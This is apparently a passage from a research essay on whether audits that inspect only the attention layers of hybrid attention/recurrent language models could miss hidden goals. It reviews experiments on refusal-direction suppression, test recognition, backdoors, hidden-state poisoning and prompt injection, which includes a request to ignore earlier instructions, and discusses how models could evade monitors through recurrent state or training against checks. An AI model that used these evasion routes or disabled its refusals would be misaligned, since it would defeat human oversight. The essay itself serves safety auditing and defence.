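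Attention can carry a persona. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes a method that encodes text descriptions as extra keys and values for a model to attend to. The method was competitive with ordinary prompting at changing a model's personality. The cache-only failures therefore reflect how these hybrids learned to use their two pathways. Further training could change that, as it did in the question-answering experiments by Lee and colleagues.

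### Naming French and answering in English

In the simplest example, the context is "Answer only in French." When the user says "Hello, how are you?", the model answers "Hello!" with only the cache and "Bonjour!" with only the state. Asked which language it should use, the cache-only model answers "French", but in English, so it can retrieve the instruction without following it.

In a test with 20 languages, Qwen3.5-9B with only the cache gave the requested language's English name 90% of the time and the language's own name for itself 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the language's own name 95% of the time. Falcon-H1-7B and Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern less consistently, and Falcon-H1-3B and Falcon-H1-34B didn't fit it. Falcon-H1-34B gave the English name more often with only the state (65% of the time) than with only the cache.

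Qwen's "Français" may mean that the state stores the instruction as well as acting on it, or only that the model was already set to write French. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

This matters for hidden goals because the component that holds a record of an instruction may not be the one that makes the model follow it. Suppose an agent is instructed to favour one supplier and not to mention this. An auditor who examines the KV cache could find the instruction, and could perhaps get the model to repeat it, but neither result would show whether the instruction still affects the agent's choices. The agent could also keep favouring the supplier while its attention heads put no weight on the instruction, just as the state-only models wrote French when the cache no longer contained the request.

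In that example, the auditor could at least read the instruction in the prompt. If a disposition built up gradually over a long session, there might be no such sentence to read, and finding no suspicious attention weights would be even less reassuring.

### Swapping the states

Kale and colleagues object that removing a component puts a model in a condition it wouldn't otherwise reach. Their objection applies to split-prefill, which deletes half of the model's memory, because a hybrid normally updates its cache and recurrent state together at every token. A cache-only model might answer in English because an all-zero recurrent state looks like the start of a new conversation, whatever the cache contains.

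Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond with a second experiment, state-swap. They write two contexts, A and B, with different dictionaries and different language instructions. The model reads each separately, then answers one shared question using the cache from A, K(A), and the state from B, m(B). For example, A might pair a key with "steel" and ask for French, while B pairs the same key with "wood" and asks for German. If the cache supplies the facts and the state supplies the language, the model should answer "steel" in a German sentence.

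In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, every answer took its value from the cache and its language from the state. The same was true of at least 99% of answers in Falcon-H1-3B, 87% to 89% in Falcon-H1-7B and 71% to 72% in Falcon-H1-34B. In the remaining answers from the 7B and 34B models, the value still came from the cache, but the language did not come from the state.

This is much stronger evidence than the deletions because both halves of the memory come from real contexts that each contain an instruction, so the model has to favour one instruction over the other. An auditor who relied on the instruction in the cache would predict the wrong language.

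The combination is still artificial, since in normal use the cache and the state always come from the same earlier text. The experiment shows which pathway determines the output when the two conflict, but not exactly how much each contributes when they agree. It covered only facts and language, so the persona results, which are the ones with clear exceptions, rest on the deletions alone.

Experiments on purely recurrent models also suggest that a recurrent state can control a model's output. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited the recurrent states of Mamba models and could make a model name a different concept. The edits were less reliable when the model had to reason from that concept. For example, replacing Brazil with Mexico in a question about the country's language should change the answer to "Spanish", but edits of this kind often made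 the model output the new concept itself. This limits what the experiments show about hidden goals, which would have to influence a model's conclusions as well as its words.

### The gist of a list

Two further tests by Afendulev and colleagues show what kind of information the state retains. In the first, the model is given a list containing words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", and is asked whether "sleep" was in it. The test comes from psychology, where people often falsely remember the missing word. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered yes.

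| Model | Related word, state only | Unrelated word, state only | Related word, cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% |

With only the state, the models usually rejected an unrelated word, but most of them often accepted a related one. The state had kept the topic of the list but not a reliable record of its words. Qwen3.5-27B accepted related words less often, but with only the state it also recognised words from the list less than half the time, so it may simply have answered "no" more often.

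The second test used lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" was in the list. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted the combined word 32% of the time, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained just one of its parts. In Qwen3.5-27B, having both parts in the list made no difference.

A memory for gist would be well suited to detecting that a conversation resembles a test, even when no single phrase reveals it. This task is more like recognising the theme of a word list than looking up a dictionary entry, but nobody has shown that a hybrid's state does it.

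### Short prompts and silent errors

Afendulev and colleagues kept the tasks small on purpose. They argue that long benchmarks require a model to retrieve facts and maintain a way of responding at the same time, so a lower score doesn't show which of the two failed. That is a fair reason, but the small tasks don't show whether a one-line instruction would still control the model after thousands of tokens of other work. Answers were also short, limited to 48 tokens for language and persona.

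The models also answered without writing out their reasoning first. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section because the models otherwise reasoned in English in every condition, which made the language test useless. An agent that writes out its reasoning could look up an instruction, restate it, and then follow the restated version, so attention might control its behaviour more than these tests suggest.

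Like the test by Lee and colleagues, split-prefill separates two stores of information but not the layers that produced their contents. Attention may have helped the model interpret "Answer only in French" before the state took over enforcing it. An auditor taking measurements while the model processes the instruction might see this.

*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think that the recurrent layers don't handle language alone. It compares a model's activations on English sentences with those on translations into 13 other languages. In ordinary transformers, the similarity rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell near the end. In hybrids, it changed abruptly around the attention layers, most of all around the first. These measurements are correlational, but they suggest that attention helps form representations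 shared across languages. The recurrent state could still control which language the model writes.

Afendulev and colleagues also found a software fault that could lead an auditor to conclude that the recurrent state carries nothing when the test never used it. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when the model reads one token at a time. If the question goes in as a block, the software ignores the state without reporting an error, and the state-only model behaves as though it had never read the context. In one model, restoring the state made no difference to the logits at first, but it changed them by up to 12.1 once the researchers fed in the question token by token. They now run this check on every model before recording a result.

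### Why document questions favour attention

Lee and colleagues performed nearly the same operation on Qwen3.5-4B. The model answered about four times as many document questions when only the attention cache kept information from earlier text as when only the recurrent state did. But in the language test, it scored 1% with only the cache and 70% with only the state.

The results differ mostly because the tasks differ. Answering a question about a document requires the document's content, and the dictionary and list tasks also show that content depends on the cache. Resetting the state at the start of the question presumably removed few instructions about how to answer, because the document came before the reset and the question after it. If Lee and colleagues had put "Answer only in French" before the document and scored the language of the answers, their results might have been much closer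 to those of Afendulev and colleagues.

Distance may also matter. The documents and questions averaged 84,000 tokens, while the language instruction was a single sentence shortly before the question. A state can probably preserve a general instruction longer than a list of facts, because the instruction takes up little space and keeps affecting each new token, but neither study measured this.

A state may still hold facts even when retrieval from it is zero. The late lookups that Kale and colleagues found shifted a model's answers but rarely changed which one ranked first, so a state can influence an answer even when it can't supply one.

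Which result is relevant to an auditor depends on the danger. A model must use attention to retrieve one name from an old file, but it may not need to retrieve anything to continue an established pattern of behavior.

### Refusal in Zamba2

Refusal is more like a trained-in goal than language or persona are, because it comes from training and they come from the prompt. It is also conditional, because the model has to detect a harmful request and change its behaviour in response.

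Bosco and Srinivasan built on earlier work on transformers, which found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. To estimate it, researchers average the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, subtract, and scale the difference to length one:

u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

If a layer's output averages (5,2) on harmful requests and (1,2) on harmless ones, the difference is (4,0) and the direction u is (1,0). Adding 4u to the output for a harmless request makes it look like the output for a harmful one, and the model may refuse. Subtracting 4u from the output for a harmful request suppresses refusal.

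Their hybrid was Zamba2-7B, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2 layers. They estimated the refusal direction in a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, and mapped it into Zamba2 with a rotation. A rotation can only reorient the activations as a whole, so it can't construct a refusal direction that wasn't already there. They then suppressed the direction at the outputs of either the Mamba layers or the attention layers. As a control, they suppressed a random direction mapped the same way. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, as judged by a separate model.

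| Outputs changed | Unmodified model | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Suppressing the refusal direction at the Mamba outputs almost eliminated refusal. Part of that effect was general disruption, since suppressing a random direction also raised compliance, but the refusal direction raised it by about 70 points more. At the attention outputs, the effect was small enough that the uncertainty ranges for the refusal and random directions overlap. An auditor who ran this test only on attention would conclude that Zamba2's refusals hardly depend on the refusal direction.

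The comparison is unequal because Bosco and Srinivasan used a strength of 12 at the Mamba outputs and 8 at the attention outputs. At strength 8, suppressing the refusal direction at the Mamba outputs still raised compliance to 60.0%, against 5.0% for the random direction, so the difference in strength doesn't explain the whole result. But the activations at the two sites differ in size, so the same strength may disturb them by different amounts. The mapping from Llama might also be less accurate at the attention outputs, which would weaken the effect there for a reason unrelated to where refusal is located.

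At strength 16, the random direction raised compliance to 85.0%, but more than half of the answers were incoherent. The researchers therefore calibrated the strength, choosing the highest they tested that kept at least 80% of answers coherent. Without the random control and the coherence check, they could have mistaken general damage to the model for evidence that they had located refusal.

Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the Mamba layers may dominate simply because there are more of them. They measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests at each site, relative to the usual size of the activations. The difference averaged 0.37 in a Mamba layer and 0.28 in an attention layer. Multiplying these averages by the 68 Mamba layers and 13 attention positions gives totals of about 25 and 3.6, so attention has roughly an eighth of the signal. They didn't test this explanation by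 intervention, and adding up signals from different layers is crude. If this explanation is right, refusal is spread through the model rather than specific to recurrent layers, and an auditor who examines few layers sees little of it.

### Strengthening refusal works at both sites

The results look different when the aim is to strengthen refusal, which was easier at Zamba2's attention layers than at its Mamba layers. On a set of adversarial requests, the unmodified model complied 31.7% of the time. Adding its own refusal direction at the attention outputs reduced this to 0.0%. Adding it at the outputs of some early Mamba layers reduced compliance to 5.0%, but only after careful calibration, and doing the same in the middle Mamba layers increased compliance.

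This evidence counts against a simple claim that refusal is located in the Mamba layers, but it is compatible with the suppression results. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong enough refusal signal from attention can reach whatever later layers act on it, even if attention normally supplies little of that signal. Suppression is the better test of how much a source normally contributes, because it shows what the model loses without it.

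An auditor who made a model deceptive by adding a "deception direction" at its attention layers would face the same ambiguity. The result would show that later layers respond to such a signal, but not that the model's own deception arises in the attention layers.

The results differed again in the smaller Zamba2-2.7B, where strengthening refusal at the Mamba outputs lowered compliance from 98.3% to 81.7%. At the attention outputs, no tested strength both reduced compliance and kept the text coherent.

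### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan found that where researchers estimate the refusal direction matters more than where they apply it. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a purely recurrent model, they estimated one direction from the outputs of individual layers, before those outputs join the residual stream. Adding it reduced compliance with adversarial requests to 6.0%, whether they added it at the layer outputs or in the residual stream. When they instead estimated the direction in the residual stream and added it there with the same strength, compliance was 100.0% and most of the text was incoherent. In Zamba2, compliance was likewise lower with a direction estimated at the attention outputs (0.0%) than with one estimated in the residual stream (36.7%).

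The researchers describe this as an empirical regularity and don't derive it from theory. It matters for a readout audit, which reads the residual stream. Those readings may be good enough for detection, since the direction mapped from Llama into Zamba2's residual stream separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly on the test set. But to test whether that signal controls the model's behaviour, an auditor would do better to re-estimate the direction from the outputs of individual layers, including the recurrent ones.

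A single component can also support good detection without controlling behavior. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe could detect harmful requests by reading a number that sets how much each token writes into the recurrent state. On prompts matched for wording, the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 95% of the time. But holding that number constant left refusal unchanged. The cache-only models that could name French but not write it had the same gap between information and control.

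These experiments locate refusal at the outputs of Mamba layers, but not necessarily in the recurrent state. A Mamba layer's output has one part that it reads from the state and another that passes the current token's input straight through. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the refusal direction to only the second part still lowered compliance from 100.0% to 17.5%, though the model also refused many more harmless requests. In two transformers, MLP outputs, which use no information from other tokens, worked about as well as attention outputs or better. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't separate the two parts in Zamba2, so the 93.3% may depend little on the model's memory of earlier tokens. An audit that ignored the recurrent layers would still miss the effect.

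### One hybrid and a confused detector

All the hybrid evidence on refusal comes from one model family, Zamba2, whose attention positions share two sets of weights. Most of the other hybrids discussed here give each attention layer its own weights. Attention layers that share weights across many depths may be less able to specialise in refusal. K3 also has a higher proportion of attention layers than Zamba2.

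Another weakness of the strengthening experiments is the detector that decided, for each request, whether to add the refusal direction. Its first version flagged every harmless request that used the stock wording of a known attack, apparently because it had learned to recognise the wording rather than the harm. Adding such requests to the training data fixed the problem at the attention outputs, but at the Mamba outputs the detector still flagged all of them. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that it isn't fit for use there.

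The suppression experiments didn't use the detector, so this doesn't undermine the 93.3% figure. But it shows that a probe that seems excellent on ordinary test prompts may be tracking their format. Here the usual remedy worked at the attention outputs but not at the recurrent outputs.

### How close are these behaviours to deception?

None of these experiments tested deception, which differs from the behaviours they did test in ways that affect where an auditor should look.

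The language and persona experiments concern dispositions that a model picks up from its context. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a recurrent state changes with each session, unlike learned weights. A goal learned in training is stored in the weights, so swapping caches and states can't move it from one run to another. The swap could move information that activates the goal, such as a sign that the conversation is a test, or a plan the model has formed during the session. The language experiments are a fairly close analogue for an agent that adopts a harmful aim partway through a task, but a loose one for a goal from training.

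Developers deliberately train models to refuse, using many examples, and refusal is easy to observe. Researchers could estimate its direction only because they had one set of prompts that reliably triggers it and another that doesn't, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has neither. Even refusal doesn't always reduce to one direction. Countering one type of attack in Falcon-Mamba required a second direction, and the same fix failed in Zamba2.

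Persona is probably the closest of the three to deception, since a deceptive model has to keep up an act, but the evidence on persona is also the weakest. Two of the nine hybrids relied more on the cache than on the state, and nobody has repeated the persona test with state-swap. The pirate and detective personas in the test were also obvious from the style of a single answer, whereas a deceptive model would try to sound normal.

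A model would also need exact recall to sustain a deception over a long session, because it would have to repeat the details of its earlier false account. In these hybrids, exact recall goes through attention, so an auditor could see the model look up that account even if its tendency to lie came from the recurrent layers. But as with the company name in the file header, an honest model would also look up what it had said earlier, so the lookup alone would not show deception.

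## What could an attention-focused audit miss?

An attention-focused audit could miss a dangerous behaviour that depends on both a model's weights and its recurrent state. The weights hold any goal learned in training, while the state holds only what has built up during one conversation. Suppose a coding model has learned to weaken security software whenever nobody seems to be testing the model. That habit is in the weights, most of which are outside the attention layers. The signs that a conversation is or isn't a test come from the conversation itself, and the model might carry them in its recurrent state, which the audit never examines.

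### Goals in the weights

Borobia and colleagues report that attention makes up 4.4% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, compared with 18.8% for the recurrent layers and 26.2% for the MLPs. Their fine-tuning experiments show that a model can improve at a task while its attention weights stay the same. Training only the MLPs on school mathematics raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score by 8.6 points and Falcon-H1-0.5B's by 12.5 points. An auditor who compared the attention layers before and after this training would find identical weights. A readout audit might still detect something in the residual stream.

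In both models, though, training only the attention layers raised the score most and used the fewest trainable parameters, so attention layers can also hold trained behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied an example closer to safety, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In three fine-tuned versions of the transformer Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the original contributions of five attention heads reduced the misbehaviour more than restoring those of other heads in the same layers.

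This is the best available evidence that a small set of heads can matter for a trained-in disposition. But attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so almost any behaviour that depends on the prompt has to involve attention. In a hybrid, recurrent layers could move some of that information instead.

In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) complicates the distinction between weights and state by training only the initial state of each recurrent layer, an array that is normally all zeros, and leaving every weight unchanged. Training on about 48 correct solutions to programming problems raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on other problems from 48.8% to 72.2%. Falcon-H1-7B's score rose from 40.5% to 71.8%. Qwen's trained initial state is a separate file of about 48 megabytes.

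Young measured how much the starting state directly influenced Qwen's predictions and found that this had faded to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. Yet in 23 of 27 newly solved problems, the answer differed from the original at the first character. Young attributes this to the recurrence, which amplifies a small early change into a different answer.

An auditor who examined only the weights would miss a change to the recurrent layers' starting state, and one who examined the attention layers would see only its indirect effects. Anyone with access to the model can easily check whether its recurrent layers start from zero. Young used the method to improve models' performance in programming and mathematics, and nobody appears to have used it to give a model a hidden goal.

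### Content that waits

A recurrent state can hold information that has no effect on the output until a later query retrieves it. In the earlier example, the state was (2.7, 5). Suppose that the second number records whether the conversation looks like a test, with 5 for yes and −5 for no. A query of (1,0) returns the same output in both cases:

(2.7, 5) · (1, 0) = 2.7

(2.7, −5) · (1, 0) = 2.7

While the query is (1,0), the layer adds the same output to the residual stream whichever value it holds, so a probe at the next attention layer can't detect which value that is unless the information also arrived by another route. When the query changes to (0,1), the outputs become 5 and −5, and the model can act on the difference immediately.

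Real queries are rarely exactly perpendicular to a stored key, so a little of the content stored under that key will usually leak into the output. But each output reveals only a small part of the state. In Kimi K3, one recurrent head's state contains 16,384 numbers (128 × 128), and a query returns 128 combinations of them. Even if the state stopped changing, an auditor would need the outputs of at least 128 different queries to reconstruct it.

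Content stored in the state has to last until the model uses it. With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, a stored value of 5 shrinks to 1.7 after ten tokens and almost to zero after 100. With a factor of 0.999, it is still 4.5 after 100 tokens and 1.8 after 1,000. Later tokens with overlapping keys also blur the stored content. A single yes-or-no judgement in a slowly decaying part of the state could plausibly last through a conversation, but a long password probably couldn't.

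That limit is the best reply to this concern. The retrieval results in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* suggest that if a plan depended on exact names or numbers from far back in the context, the model would still have to retrieve them through attention. The KV cache can also hold content that has no effect until a head gives it some weight, but the auditor can at least examine each entry separately.

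The arithmetic proves that recurrent layers can hold information that doesn't affect the answer until conditions change, and one experiment on real hybrids comes close to showing this. Kale and colleagues found that the top recurrent layers of some models held facts that rarely changed the answer until the researchers weakened the answer coming from the layers below. These were ordinary facts about where people were, and there was no reason to conceal them.

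Planted triggers would be a more direct test, because a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Researchers have built backdoors into recurrent models that process images. *BadViM* (2025) planted one in Vision Mamba by manipulating its hidden state, the equivalent of the recurrent state. It notes that ordinary triggers work poorly in this model because the state's decay weakens isolated disturbances. *BadScan* (2024) built a backdoor into the architecture of a similar model, so the backdoor doesn't depend on particular weights and retraining is less likely to remove it.

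Neither model is a hybrid or processes language. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a backdoor that relies on a hybrid language model's recurrent state to retain its trigger, so auditors have no real example to practise on.

### Evidence that builds up slowly

A model might conclude that it is being tested from many weak cues, none of which would be enough alone. A recurrent layer is well suited to adding them up. Suppose that each cue adds 0.1 to one entry in the state, that a cue arrives with every token, and that the decay is 0.99. The total passes 5 after 69 tokens and levels off near 10:

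0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

One cue per token is unrealistically frequent, but a decay of 0.999 gives nearly the same limit with one cue every ten tokens. If the model changes its behaviour when the total passes 5, removing any one cue lowers the total by at most 0.1 and usually won't affect the behaviour. An auditor who removed tokens one at a time to find the cause would probably not find it.

Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved that a hybrid can combine a running tally like this with an attention lookup. In the task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a position in the string. It has to answer yes if exactly one of two things is true: the digit at that position is 1, or the whole string contains an odd number of ones.

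For example, the string 1011 has an odd number of ones, and its second digit is 0. Only the statement about the whole string is true, so the answer for position 2 is yes. If the first digit changes to 0, the number of ones becomes even and the answer becomes no. In Steifer's construction, one recurrent layer tracks whether the count is odd or even, and two attention layers find the requested position and fetch its digit. The attention layers perform the same lookup for both strings even though the answers differ. Changing any digit except the requested one reverses the answer, so no digit stands out as the cause.

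Under the assumptions of Steifer's proof, which include fixed numerical precision, an attention-only model of fixed depth can solve long versions of the task only by writing out many intermediate tokens, while the hybrid needs none. A hybrid could therefore do some computations internally that an attention-only model would have to write out, and auditors who rely on the model's written reasoning would miss them.

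Steifer chose the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a mechanism. The proof also supports the case for inspecting attention, because a purely recurrent model can solve the task for a string of n digits only if its state holds at least n − 1 bits, however much the model writes out. A small state can't store a long text, although it can keep a tally of it.

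Attention can also combine weak cues. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens returns their average, which could reflect how artificial a conversation seems overall. The auditor would see diffuse weights that single out no token. If a recurrent layer does the averaging instead, the attention weights may show no pattern.

In the closest experiment on a hybrid, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. Researchers can use the sign as a label for each answer to check whether other methods detect the same recognition inside the model.

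The best versions of three detection methods did only moderately well. Each used the model's activations before the sign appeared to try to rank prompts that produced the sign above prompts that didn't. Their median success rates across four test sets were between 63% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Donnelly and colleagues had built all three on the original model, so none included any information about the sign.

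This shows that a hybrid can recognise a test without mentioning it, but the recognition seems to rely on fairly obvious cues. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In one benchmark, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign almost perfectly. An auditor could point to that word, so this result fits the argument for a narrow audit better than it fits slow accumulation.

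Donnelly and colleagues didn't compare attention layers with recurrent layers or study test recognition that builds up over a long session. Slow accumulation in a hybrid's recurrent state is therefore still a plausible mechanism, but nobody has demonstrated it for test recognition, let alone for a hidden goal.

### Directing attention and acting after it

Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers can also build the query that attention uses, and Kale and colleagues found that some can retrieve facts after the last attention layer. Both groups demonstrated this in real hybrids, but only for simple lookups. If recurrent layers did the same for a hidden goal, an auditor could see the lookup in the attention weights and start there, but the weights would not show what prompted it or what happened afterwards.

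### Inputs that overwrite the state

An outsider could also interfere with a model's recurrent state. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found short phrases that make recurrent layers lose much of what they have stored.

If six tokens in a row each make a layer keep only 30% of its old state, a state of (2.7, 5) shrinks to about (0.002, 0.004), and the new state comes mostly from what those six tokens add. In the first layer of a Mamba model, the best six-token string left the state pointing in almost the same direction as if no text had come before it.

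To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues gave models a research paper's abstract, then one of seven phrases in plain language, then six unrelated abstracts. The models answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The table gives results for prompts that ended with a reminder to focus on that abstract. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Lowest score with any of the seven |
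|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 0.275 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 |

Mamba lost much of its limited ability to retrieve information, while Jamba wasn't affected, probably because its attention layers could still find the abstract in the KV cache. Pythia's scores were too close to zero from the start to be informative, but SmolLM3, a capable transformer, resisted these phrases.

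Only one phrase lowered Nemotron-3-Nano's score, and it may not have done so by overwriting the model's state. The same phrase left Mamba's score unchanged and raised the score of a purely recurrent Mamba-2 model, which has the same type of recurrent layer as Nemotron.

An automated search found a string, containing a special control token, that reduced Jamba to guessing. But the string also worked on Pythia, which has no recurrent state to overwrite. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the string, and Nemotron resisted the control token when it was used alone. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that the string probably exploits more than the recurrent state.

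They consider prompt injection better evidence that hybrids are vulnerable. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing for someone else. The next table gives the attack's success on a scale from 0 to 1. A fake completion is text that makes the model's task look already finished. The combined version adds other distractions, including a request to ignore earlier instructions.

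| Model | Injected instruction alone | After a fake completion | After the combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The combined version made the attack 1.52 times as successful on Jamba and 1.27 times as successful on the smaller Llama, but less successful on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the difference to Jamba's recurrent layers. This is doubtful because fake completions, which caused most of the damage in their tests on Mamba, increased the attack's success by about 46% on both Jamba and the larger Llama. The three models were also trained differently, which could explain much of the variation.

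The questions about abstracts in these experiments test retrieval, which hybrids can do with attention. In the language experiments described earlier, however, hybrids relied on the recurrent state to keep following an instruction. A phrase that overwrote this state might therefore make a model stop obeying a safety instruction that is still in its KV cache, and an auditor who inspected only attention might see nothing wrong. This case should worry an auditor most, but nobody appears to have tested it.

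Two detectors look for such attacks in recurrent computation. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) run a separate Mamba model over incoming text and use its layers' outputs to classify each token as harmless or malicious. They tested this on copies of 2,483 résumés, some with malicious phrases and others with harmless ones. The detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 95.9% for tokens and 99.3% for whole documents. The document score was 91.6% for phrases structured differently from those in the training data.

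CLASP only screens the input, so it can protect any language model, but it can't show whether that model's own state has lost any information.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors how much of its state each recurrent layer keeps at each token. Most of the tests used Mamba-130M, a small purely recurrent model. Bonetto's attack lowered the average retention from 0.98 to 0.32 and the model's accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%.

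| Layers monitored | F1 against ordinary attacks | F1 against attackers who adapt to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.619 | 0.370 |
| All 24 | 0.961 | 0.842 |

Monitoring a single layer worked badly even before attackers adapted, so an audit that checks just a few recurrent layers may miss this kind of attack. Bonetto also argues that checking outputs alone cannot catch every such attack, because a model's text can remain plausible after its memory has collapsed.

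The evidence so far suggests that attention protects hybrids from most of the harm to retrieval. Both detectors also take little compute, so an auditor could add one to an attention-focused audit without understanding everything in the recurrent state.

### Training against the check

An attention-based check could become less reliable if developers train a model to pass it. The model might learn to drop the bad behaviour, or to produce it using components that the check doesn't cover. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers would be an obvious place for that computation. Lee and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning with an auxiliary loss can greatly increase what these layers carry.

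There is some evidence of this kind of displacement in other models. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained to give little attention to certain words could still use them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that misalignment could return, largely through earlier layers, after training with a penalty at one layer.

The auditor would see warning signs in the attention layers fade during training, just as they would if the model had really improved. A check could help show whether the improvement was real only if it also covered the recurrent layers and was not used in training.

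Developers could create similar pressure without training on the check directly, by retraining until a version passes. Suppose a check catches 90% of models with a hidden goal. If ten versions all have the goal and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The version that passes is more likely to be one whose goal operates outside the attention layers.

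No published experiment has moved a hidden goal from attention into a hybrid's recurrent state. Some behaviour would probably be hard to move there, such as sabotage that depends on recalling an exact name from much earlier in the context.

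## Can existing tools inspect the recurrent layers?

Limiting an audit to the attention layers makes the most sense if the recurrent layers are too opaque or too resource-intensive to inspect. But researchers already have several tools that can inspect them, and the simplest is to read the residual stream.

### Reading the stream at every layer

In an ordinary hybrid, a recurrent layer can affect the model's output only through what it adds to the residual stream. If h is the stream at one token and o is what layer l adds to it, then:

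hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + oₗ

An auditor can find what a layer added to the stream by subtracting the stream's value before the layer from its value after. If the stream goes from (1,4) to (3,4), the layer added (2,0). The calculation is the same for attention and recurrent layers, so recording the stream at every layer and token captures everything that either kind of layer adds to it.

A recurrent layer's state depends only on the layer's weights, its starting state and the inputs it has received from the residual stream. An auditor with a complete record of those inputs could recompute the state at any token, so in principle an auditor could inspect every part of a hybrid model.

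Running simple probes at every layer also takes little compute. A linear probe on Kimi K3 has one parameter for each of the stream's 7,168 numbers, plus a constant. Probes at all 93 layers would have about 670,000 parameters in total, and probes at just the 24 attention layers would have about 170,000. Both totals are tiny next to K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, so leaving out the recurrent layers saves almost no compute.

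Stored content appears in the stream only when the model uses it, so this approach misses content that is still unused in the state, like the 5 that no query had retrieved in the earlier example. An auditor could recover that content by recomputing the state, but would still have to interpret the large array of numbers that contains it.

This could make a probe's results misleading. In the dictionary experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the choice of entry came from the Address block's state. A probe on that block's input at the last token would therefore be in the wrong place, even though the stream had carried the key a few tokens earlier.

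*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) points out that truncating the KV cache can't restore an earlier recurrent state. An auditor who becomes suspicious late in a session therefore also needs saved copies of earlier states or a rerun of the session.

### How much there is to save

Saving copies of the recurrent state takes a manageable amount of storage if the auditor doesn't save one at every token. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) gives sizes for Qwen3.5-27B, which has 16 attention layers and 48 recurrent layers. Its KV cache grows by 65,536 bytes per token, while its recurrent layers hold 147.8 MiB (about 155 million bytes) however long the input is.

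| Tokens so far | KV cache | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.5 MiB | 147.8 MiB |
| 10,000 | 625 MiB | 147.8 MiB |
| 100,000 | 6,250 MiB | 147.8 MiB |

The recurrent state and the KV cache are the same size at about 2,400 tokens. Saving the state at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 1.4 TiB, but saving it every 1,000 tokens would take about 1.4 GiB. The auditor could then rerun the model from the nearest earlier copy, with the KV cache cut back to the same token.

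The copies have to be precise. When Kvedaras and Rasymas rounded the recurrent states of Kimi-Linear, a smaller relative of K3, from 32 to 16 bits per number, the model's next-token predictions changed by 0.045 in KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

### Attention Residuals

K3 complicates the residual-stream argument because its layers don't receive a simple running total. In an ordinary stream, every layer's output has the same weight, so the share of any one layer shrinks as the total grows. Moonshot AI's researchers call this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Their remedy, Attention Residuals, replaces the sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer l:

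aₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ

αₗ,ᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qₗ₋₁ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

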